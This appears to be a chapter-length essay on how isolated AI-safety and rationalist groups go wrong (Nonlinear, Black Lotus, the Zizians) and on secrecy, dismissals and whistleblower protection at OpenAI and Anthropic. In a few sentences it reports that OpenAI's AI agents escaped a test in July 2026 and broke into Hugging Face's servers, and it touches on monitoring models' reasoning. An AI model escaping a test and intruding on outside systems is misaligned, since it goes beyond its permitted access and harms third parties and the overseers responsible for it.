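Nonlinear is an incubator that helps people start projects to reduce the danger from AI. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, who were a couple, founded it in 2021 and ran it with Spartz's brother Drew. The three lived together and moved to a new rental once or twice a month, often in another country. In 2022 two employees, known publicly as Alice and Chloe, lived and traveled with them.

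Ben Pace managed a shared office in the Bay Area for people working on AI risk and related causes. When Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit, he heard secondhand that former employees felt mistreated but were afraid to come forward. He let the two visit anyway, because anyone could abuse a system that banned people over vague anonymous complaints. A second warning led him to spend 100 to 200 hours investigating. He spoke to 10 to 15 people and had a three-hour conversation with the founders.

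Pace (2023), in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, concluded that both employees had been through "quite horrendous experiences" and that the founders were largely responsible for these experiences and for the employees' silence afterwards. Woods had told him she expected an understanding with employees that neither side would say bad things about the other. Pace objected to this on principle. Sabien had kept a similar truce with CFAR without anyone asking him to.

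Three months later the founders published a rebuttal with an appendix of about 200 pages. In *Nonlinear's Evidence*, Woods (2023) called the employees' claims false, misleading or exaggerated.

| Subject | What the employees told Pace | What the founders answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | They received $1,000 a month and depended on the founders for nearly everything else | The whole package was worth about $70,000 a year, and Alice set her own pay once she asked for cash |
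| Housing | The founders refused requests for a separate rental | Alice lived elsewhere for two of her four months |
| Friends and family | The founders advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including relatives and partners | Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five months, and Alice spent a month with her family |
| Speaking out | They feared retaliation if they quit or criticized Nonlinear | Woods only warned Alice that she would defend herself against falsehoods |

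The two sides largely agree about the monthly payment. The founders' figure of $70,000 includes about $58,000 for travel and living costs. That may be a fair estimate of what they spent, but an employee can't save the value of a room or use it to rent somewhere else after a quarrel. Paying people mostly in housing and travel makes them dependent on their employer, even if the employer is generous. Pace reported that Alice had €700 in her account when she quit. The founders reply that she had a second account and a business that she said earned about $3,000 a month.

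Some of the contradictions are weaker than they look. The founders could have refused a request for separate housing one month and let Alice live elsewhere in another. Chloe's boyfriend could have stayed for two months even if someone had earlier advised her to see less of him. But his stay is hard to reconcile with constant isolation, and a reader who knew only Pace's account would probably have imagined something worse.

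Nonlinear's founders say that only two of their 21 employees complained. Pace counted about seven staff, most of them remote. Remote staff didn't experience living with their employers, and both employees who lived with the founders complained. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but "two of 21" makes living with the founders look safer than the evidence allows.

The retaliation charge matters most for error correction. By Woods's own paraphrase, she told Alice to stop attacking her, and said that if she had to tell the truth about what Alice had done, it would end Alice's career. She considered this a fair warning to someone spreading falsehoods. But an employer who mistakenly believes a complaint is false will send the same warning, so an employee with a true complaint would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

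### Judging the dispute in public

Pace warned readers that he had searched for negative information about the founders rather than a balanced picture. He suggested that they first guess how bad the worst credible findings from such a search would be, and then ask whether his were worse. The search may also have missed some negative information. Becker (2023), in *Why include Drew?*, noted that Pace had reason to leave out stories that were less objective or harder to prove.

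Pace was most confident about claims he had heard from several people, such as the low pay and the isolation. But the founders say that Alice and Chloe had been telling their stories for a year and a half, so some of these people may have been repeating what the two had told them. Pace's confidence is better supported where he saw bank records or messages, or where the founders confirmed a point.

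The rebuttal is selective too. The founders told readers that they could stop once they had seen enough falsehoods to doubt the remaining claims. Nonlinear disputed at least 85 of Pace's claims. If 20 of these were wrong and 65 were right, and the rebuttal covered the 20 first, a reader who stopped after ten would conclude that Pace had got nearly everything wrong. To estimate how accurate he was, a reader would have to pick claims at random and check the evidence for each. Few people will do that with a 200-page appendix.

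The founders say they offered Pace evidence before he published and that he refused to look at it. If so, waiting to read it would probably have prevented some errors. Emerson Spartz complained that in the meantime Nonlinear's comments got buried and readers mistook Pace's short summary of its position for its full response. Pace added a note about the disputed claims to the top of his post. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post scored 432 points and the rebuttal 151, although each drew about 500 comments. Readers may have found the rebuttal unconvincing, but some had probably made up their minds before it appeared.

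Waiting was also hard on the employees. Becker, whom Pace had interviewed, said the account came out a year and a half after the events because the people involved did not want to spend more effort on them. Chloe wrote that before Pace published, she had never been sure whom she could safely tell. The rebuttal then included a lot of private information about both women, which the founders said they had to publish to explain why the two had felt mistreated. That disclosure may discourage employees elsewhere from making complaints.

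Pace ended his investigation about a week after publishing. Neither he nor the founders were neutral investigators who could question everyone and see all the messages, so it remains unclear what the founders said in private about families and partners, and how far the two employees' fear of retaliation was justified. Nonlinear's employees lived with their employers but, as far as either account shows, did no secret research. The case is therefore mainly evidence about the effects of shared housing and of employers deciding where their employees live.

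### What Brennan's interviewees described

Ozy Brennan's article of August 2025 compares several groups. Brennan is a rationalist, and the ten interviewees included exes, a family friend and former clients. People who distrust journalists were probably more candid with Brennan as a result. But Brennan did not choose the interviewees at random, and knew which groups had gone wrong before asking what life in them was like.

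Academics who study abusive groups often treat a group's beliefs as excuses for what really controls members, such as threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the main problem in their groups. They may be right, since they experienced the groups firsthand. But people who pride themselves on their reasoning may find it less humiliating to have followed a bad argument than to have given in to pressure.

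Brennan connects the danger to two qualities that rationalists admire: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even through unusual or rule-breaking behavior. A mathematician can study a strange theory for years without hurting anyone, but a person who lives by it needs it to be right. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often still let others think for them. These rationalists have given up society's way of catching errors without replacing it with their own.

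Brennan's most useful question was about daily life. People in or close to the troubled groups remembered talking endlessly about psychology and one another. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled an intention to let down one's comrades. People from basically functional groups talked about jobs, writing and cooking. Brennan concludes that groups do better when their work has some outside test, such as whether a program runs. The difference between Leverage's psychology teams and its cryptocurrency team fits this pattern.

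Long conversations could also be a symptom of distrust, since people who already distrust each other have more to talk about. Brennan's interviewees may remember the worst evenings most clearly. Researchers could find out whether the long conversations or the distrust came first by asking members of many groups how they spend their week and then following the groups for several years.

### Black Lotus and Benton House

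Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its members borrowed ideas from a roleplaying game, *Mage: The Ascension*. They hoped these ideas would help them see past social conventions and take control of their lives. They thought the camp's leader, Brent Dill, understood the ideas best, which gave him a lot of control over the members. Brennan reports an accusation of rape against Dill, and interviewees described violations of sexual boundaries and people being coerced into taking drugs. The article quotes no reply from Dill.

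According to Brennan, Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. When an outsider was popular or respected, Dill would find or invent a way in which that person exploited somebody weaker. One interviewee considered this teaching the worst harm, worse than the sexual misconduct or the drugs, and took a long time to trust people again. The teaching was also what Lalich would call a self-sealing belief. It protected Dill from criticism because members had learned to look for a selfish motive behind anything an outsider said.

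Dill also persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so it seemed worth spending any amount of time, money and emotional energy on making him better. This reasoning resembles the arithmetic of saving 8 billion lives, with his future achievements in place of the lives. Nobody could check how great those achievements would be, or whether another sleepless night spent looking after him would bring them closer.

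When a member objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others to talk to that person. If three of them told Dill he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. If each of four followers independently had a 30% chance of taking his side, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did, so he could usually find someone. The objector would hear from one person who supported Dill and never learn about the other three. In Asch's experiments, a single ally made it much easier to resist a majority, and Dill's method kept potential allies from finding each other.

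Not everyone remembers the camp as a disaster. One member had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days managing a dozen people, and found he did it well. Brennan lists building a giant dome in the desert among the healthy activities that bring a group into contact with the real world. The dome gave Black Lotus an outside test of its construction work, since everyone could see whether it stood up, but not of how Dill treated people.

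Benton House also had members in a bad state who believed they were helping to save the world. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community. At the house, people learned to drive, found their first programming jobs and played calibration games, in which players say how confident they are in their answers and then find out how often they were right. Blume became less depressed and learned to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. He also thinks nobody could keep up that intensity forever.

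Urgency, shared housing and recruiting people who are struggling therefore don't always ruin a group. Brennan thinks Blume's housemates turned his belief in the cause into practical skills. Yudkowsky, whose essays had brought these people together, stayed out of running the house, so members were not competing for the approval of a live-in leader. These explanations fit the case, but a housemate who left unhappy might describe Benton House differently.

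### From CFAR workshops to boats and box trucks

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small circle around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruism and rationalist communities. The people in this circle don't use the name, and deny having a clear leader or even being a group. Their shared ideology combines veganism, anarchism and concern about AI.

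LaSota attended CFAR events. Anna Salamon opposed LaSota's admission to one program because of her behavior at earlier ones, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns. Meanwhile, to avoid Bay Area rents, LaSota and several friends lived on sailboats in Berkeley, then bought an old tugboat in Alaska and sailed it to a harbor south of San Francisco. They could not keep up with the repairs, and some eventually moved into trailers and converted trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California.

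In November 2019 LaSota and three others, some in robes and masks, protested at a retreat center where CFAR was holding an event and children were staying. A caller led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters were armed, and police responded in force and arrested all four. The protesters accused CFAR staff of making a false report and sued Sonoma County for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but a court dismissed the suit. An anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the protesters' circle a cult and named it the Zizians.

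Later associates of the Zizians withdrew from people they had known. Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematician who worked as a trader in New York, attended a CFAR event in 2019 and reportedly cut off her friends in the fall of 2023. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had become a Zizian was disappearing from the internet for months. Withdrawing like this kept old friends from noticing whether something was wrong. But by then the rationalist community had also excluded the group, and outsiders can't tell whether friendlier contact would have changed anything.

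### A theory about threats

Brennan thinks the violence followed directly from an unusual reading of decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. Yudkowsky had developed "timeless decision theory", in which people choose as if their choice also determines what anyone who accurately predicts them will expect. Under this theory, giving in to blackmail can be a mistake even when paying costs less than the threatened damage.

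Suppose blackmailers can tell in advance who will pay. A person who always pays $100 might receive 20 threats a year and lose $2,000, while a person who never pays might receive only one and lose $1,000 when the blackmailer carries it out. The second person is better off, although paying would have been cheaper in that one case. But if blackmailers can't tell the two apart, the one who refuses also receives 20 threats, and loses $20,000 if the blackmailers carry them all out.

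According to Brennan, the Zizians took this much further and believed that they should always escalate when threatened. The argument about blackmail gives no reason to attack the blackmailer. It also applies poorly to landlords and police officers, because a landlord who sues over unpaid rent or an officer who stops a car is usually following a routine, not picking out someone likely to give in.

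Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because members cut themselves off and there are no former members to ask. But there is at least one former member, a participant in the 2019 protest who told an interviewer that they had broken off contact in 2022, before the first death. Brennan also treats it as settled that Zizians committed the violence, although the people charged have not been tried. Prosecutors allege a more ordinary motive for Lind's killing, that he was about to testify against people accused of attacking him.

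Brennan's strongest evidence that beliefs mattered more than coercion is the case of Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Lind. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody appears to have been in a position to keep him awake or control his friendships. If he is acquitted, the case will no longer support Brennan's argument.

### Six deaths and the cases in court

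WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes six deaths and prosecutions in three states. News reports up to mid-November 2026 record no conviction for any of the deaths.

| Date and place | Who died | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters, whom Lind shot after, he said, several people had stabbed him | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face murder charges because prosecutors say their attack led to the shooting; trial due in January 2027 |
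| December 31, 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, has faced murder charges since June 2026 |
| January 17, 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
| January 20, 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut faces a charge of murdering Maland and a possible death sentence |

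Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) reports that Michelle Zajko was charged in Pennsylvania and that authorities do not believe she acted alone. Months earlier, Zajko had denied any role and suggested in a court filing that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

In Vermont, prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire during a traffic stop, and that another agent then wounded her and killed Bauckholt. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers say agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" even though they knew Bauckholt had a valid visa, as Elder-Connors (2026) reported in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*. Another filing, which Keays (2026) covered in *‘Substantial concerns’*, questions whether the officers' accounts are accurate and candid.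 According to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), the defense had waited 18 months for evidence and feared officers might delete material from their personal phones.

The first hearing in more than a year took place on September 28. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that Judge Christina Reiss was no longer willing to leave the sharing of evidence unsupervised. She set another hearing for November 23.

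The charges against LaSota in Maryland concern guns, drugs and trespassing, not the deaths. Police arrested her there in February 2025 with Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. A state court postponed their trial to June 2026. Blank left jail on $15,000 bail in February, and Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that he had to live alone and wear a GPS tracker. LaSota has also pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. On November 12, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

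### How little the case says about research groups

The Zizians wrote about AI but never ran a research organization, so they had no research program for outsiders to review and no donors asking for results. They hid from the police and former friends, which is a different kind of secrecy from MIRI's policy of keeping results private. Even the influence of a charismatic leader is disputed. LaSota's blog clearly mattered to some readers, and authorities call her the apparent leader, but the people around her deny having one.

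The Zizians' link to CFAR proves little, because CFAR taught many people who never harmed anyone, and its staff noticed LaSota's behavior and eventually excluded her. Brennan sees a resemblance between the Zizians, Leverage and Black Lotus in their long, inward-looking conversations about psychology, but one interviewee who had described that pattern did not think the Zizians fit it.

The trials may produce messages and sworn testimony about how these people made decisions. But a jury decides who did what, and can convict without settling whether decision theory, isolation or fear of prison was the reason. Until such evidence appears, the case is a reason to worry when a small, isolated circle concludes from an abstract argument that violence is justified. It gives almost no information about whether an ordinary AI safety team that works in secret will misjudge its research.

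## Safety staff and secrecy in the large AI companies

Safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have salaries, written contracts and homes of their own, but they still work under urgency and secrecy, and sometimes under a leader whom many staff consider irreplaceable.

Some of the urgency comes from competition. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other and Chinese companies while both prepare to list their shares. Launch dates can then limit testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter from twenty House Democrats about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast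 so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this exchange from *The New York Times* and complained that OpenAI had not mentioned it in its reply to an earlier letter. Months after the warning, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the *Times* report is right, OpenAI's executives treated the warning much as NASA treated the foam, as an unproven worry that the schedule left no time to study.

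Companies keep their model designs secret from commercial rivals and spies, so staff cannot discuss much of their work with friends outside the company, and outsiders rarely see a model before its release.

Money can make staff freer or more dependent. A researcher with savings and offers from rival companies can quit far more easily than Nonlinear's Alice, who had €700 in her account. But much of the pay is private company stock, which staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, so someone with $2 million in stock and little in the bank still needs the employer's goodwill after leaving.

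### The board that could not explain itself

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company that day.

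The board's announcement gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff and investors asked for examples and got none. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision was not about malfeasance or the company's safety practices, which made the lack of examples harder to understand.

Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. According to the letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit set up to protect humanity could defend that view, but the argument was unlikely to persuade people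 whose jobs were at stake. Altman was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep a seat on the new one.

Many staff admired Altman, and hundreds posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Microsoft's offer made signing safe, while anyone who refused would have been one of a few dozen among hundreds of colleagues who signed. The signatures therefore can't show how much of the support came from belief in Altman's gifts, as in Weber's account of charisma, and how much from money or from pressure like that in Asch's experiments.

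Toner partly explained the silence in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors told almost nobody beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. In October 2025, in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would make such discussions "disappear".

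Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Publishing the evidence would have exposed her as the source, but hiding the source meant that nobody had checked the evidence properly. Sutskever testified that he had believed what Murati told him, had not confirmed some of it with the people involved, and later realized he knew it only secondhand. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the firing.

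The board was in effect telling 770 people that it had private evidence. Employees who had worked with Altman for years and hardly knew the directors had little reason to change their minds on that basis. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but secrecy had kept them from building a case they could show to anyone else.

Toner said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he several times gave them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. OpenAI says Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to a review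 by the law firm WilmerHale.

WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that the directors had acted hastily, without giving him a chance to respond.

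Toner and the reviewers may disagree less than it appears. No dangerous product led to the firing, but directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, as Effective Ventures did after FTX, and the board that received the findings existed because Altman had returned. Congress was still asking questions in May 2026, when the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest in a letter that mentioned the firing.

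### How the non-disparagement agreements worked

Six months after the board crisis, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been getting departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Several clauses in different documents combined to make the promise hard to refuse.

| Clause | What it required or allowed | How it discouraged criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Departing staff had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested equity | Refusing could cost pay they had already earned |
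| Non-disparagement | Those who signed could not criticize OpenAI, with no end date | It covered true statements and opinions |
| Confidentiality | They could not reveal that the agreement existed | Outsiders could not tell why former staff were quiet |
| Share sales | OpenAI could decide who took part in sales of its stock | Even people who kept their equity might be unable to turn it into cash |

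"Vested" equity is stock that an employee has already earned by working for an agreed time. Most people who joined OpenAI probably did not expect to have to sign anything else to keep it. In some cases Piper examined, departing employees had seven days to sign the exit documents, which left little time to find a lawyer. Leverage's agreements had also restricted what members could publish, but Leverage had no stock worth millions.

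Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance and forecasting, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The story came out partly because his refusal left him free to describe what he had been asked to sign.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature. His signature does not prove that he lied, because an executive can sign a long document without reading it closely. But even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat of losing it could still keep former employees quiet.

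Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity and to release them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual. It later said former staff could take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff. Former staff still had to protect confidential information. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to equity. In July 2024 it said it was removing these terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

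In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for protection when they raise risks inside the company or in public (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). The Verge lists the letter's principles, which include no non-disparagement clauses, no retaliation and a verifiably anonymous way to report problems. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are too narrow because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

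In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up rewards for reporting violations and ask permission before talking to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected such reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan then wrote to Altman to ask about whistleblower protections, and their letter also cited coverage of the 2023 firing.

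### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI had already given up the contracts when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The dispute over their dismissal is about confidential information, which the 2024 changes did not affect.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on problems such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of bad intentions. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

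In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak, Balesni and Wang each describe a different reason OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak recalls being told, without details or anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni recalls hearing that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

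Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller defense in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that Wang had received access to the recruiting inbox and asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. They say that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to *The Information*, and say the story damaged their own work.

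OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Somebody leaking secrets would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who work in computer security or value privacy. The company did have reason to be nervous. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI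 engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Nobody has publicly connected the three researchers to that case.

The two sides agree that the researchers talked to outsiders but disagree about whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing them during the investigation. OpenAI could settle much of this by naming the rule each person broke and the date it took effect, though it may be unable to describe the information involved. Until OpenAI names those rules and dates, someone still at the company can't tell whether a call to METR is part of the job or a reason for dismissal, so the safest choice is not to call. The dismissals can discourage such calls even if OpenAI was right about all three.

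OpenAI and its researchers had a similar argument about what staff could show to outsiders two and a half years earlier, after the company dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. The company said he had leaked information. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback after checking it for sensitive material, and that his troubles began when he sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that the memo had led to his dismissal.

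The House Democrats who wrote to Altman on October 29 asked what the three researchers had shared and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. The best test of the retaliation charge would be to compare the researchers' treatment with that of staff who mishandled information for other reasons. If OpenAI had only warned an engineer who showed a design to a friend at a startup, for example, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

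### Whether to leave or stay

Other employees left by choice. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

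The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He stayed in his job, so Anthropic tolerated a blunt public statement from at least one senior person. A junior researcher with most of their savings in the company's stock might not be, or feel, as free to speak.

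David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an appeal in Transformer headlined *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and so he believed what he needed to believe to continue. Employees whose income also depends on the work have an even stronger motive to reason this way, and they can't tell by introspection whether they are doing it.

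Safety staff also have good reasons to stay. They see problems before anyone outside does, and METR needed people inside to answer its questions when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Iannaccone's model suggests that departures can also make the remaining group more uniform. Korbak and others, who had good reason to be bitter, urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

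Staff have also protested without quitting. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Each researcher may be right that a competitor would carry on, so no single resignation solves the problem Coxon described, but staff at several companies can ask for a slowdown that applies to all those companies.

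Benton (2026) took another way out by moving to the evaluator METR, as he describes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. People who move to an evaluator can still use what they know but no longer depend on the company for pay. They also keep habits and friendships from the old job, so an evaluator staffed mainly by former employees may share the companies' blind spots.

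An employee who stays for good reasons will sound much like one who stays because of the motivated reasoning Bengio describes. One way to tell them apart is for employees to write down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model that failed its own safety tests, and show the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Employees who stay can use several formal channels. The law protects only certain people, who report certain things to certain recipients.

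| Channel | Who may report | What | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Mostly staff | Suspected breaches of law or company rules, often including safety commitments | Managers, company lawyers or an anonymous hotline | The employer's promise not to retaliate |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | They can sue; if the report contributed to the punishment, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
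| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress or a manager | Would allow a complaint to the Labor Department and then a lawsuit, with reinstatement and double back pay |
| European Union rules | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Retaliation is illegal, and the employer has to justify any punishment |

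Company policies cover the widest range of concerns but give the weakest protection, because the company that promises not to retaliate also decides whether it has. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed to have published its policy in full. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 included a way for staff to report anonymously when the company breaks its own safety rules. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack used an internal route and reached the right people, but according to the lawmakers, their warning did not change the tests.

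SB 53 is meant to make internal reports harder to ignore. The largest developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share each report at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any who are accused in it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors might have been better off starting from regular reports of this kind than from a secret memo.

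The state law sets a high threshold, however, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher who thinks the monitoring is poor may be unable to show such a specific danger before something goes wrong, a difficulty Thiokol's engineers also had before the Challenger launch. The researcher has a better chance if the company has published a promise to monitor its models, because the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

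The special protection also does not cover many of the people and conversations in this year's disputes. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he might not have counted as a covered employee, and he spoke to the public, which is not a listed recipient. Korbak and Balesni probably did count, but METR and Redwood are not on the list either. Older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, but it would not cover a conversation with an evaluator either. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of reports under SB 53. Until then, outsiders have no official count of these reports.

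Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching version in the House. It would cover contractors and former staff, and employers could not make people sign away its protections. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, an existing law will protect staff who report fraud against shareholders. That law would help someone who knows that the company misled investors about safety, but not someone who thinks a company that has been honest with investors is making a terrible mistake.

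In Europe, the AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive is the only one of these laws that says when people may go public. They may do so if official reports led to no proper action, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but it is unclear whether a European court could do much if an American employer then fired them.

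The best-known warnings of 2026 reached the public through resignations, posts on X and newspapers. Coxon was also due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on October 5, after the council's speaker urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Some confidential reports may have worked without becoming public, so the public record may understate how useful formal channels are. But it also suggests that people with serious concerns often expect going public to achieve more than calling a hotline.

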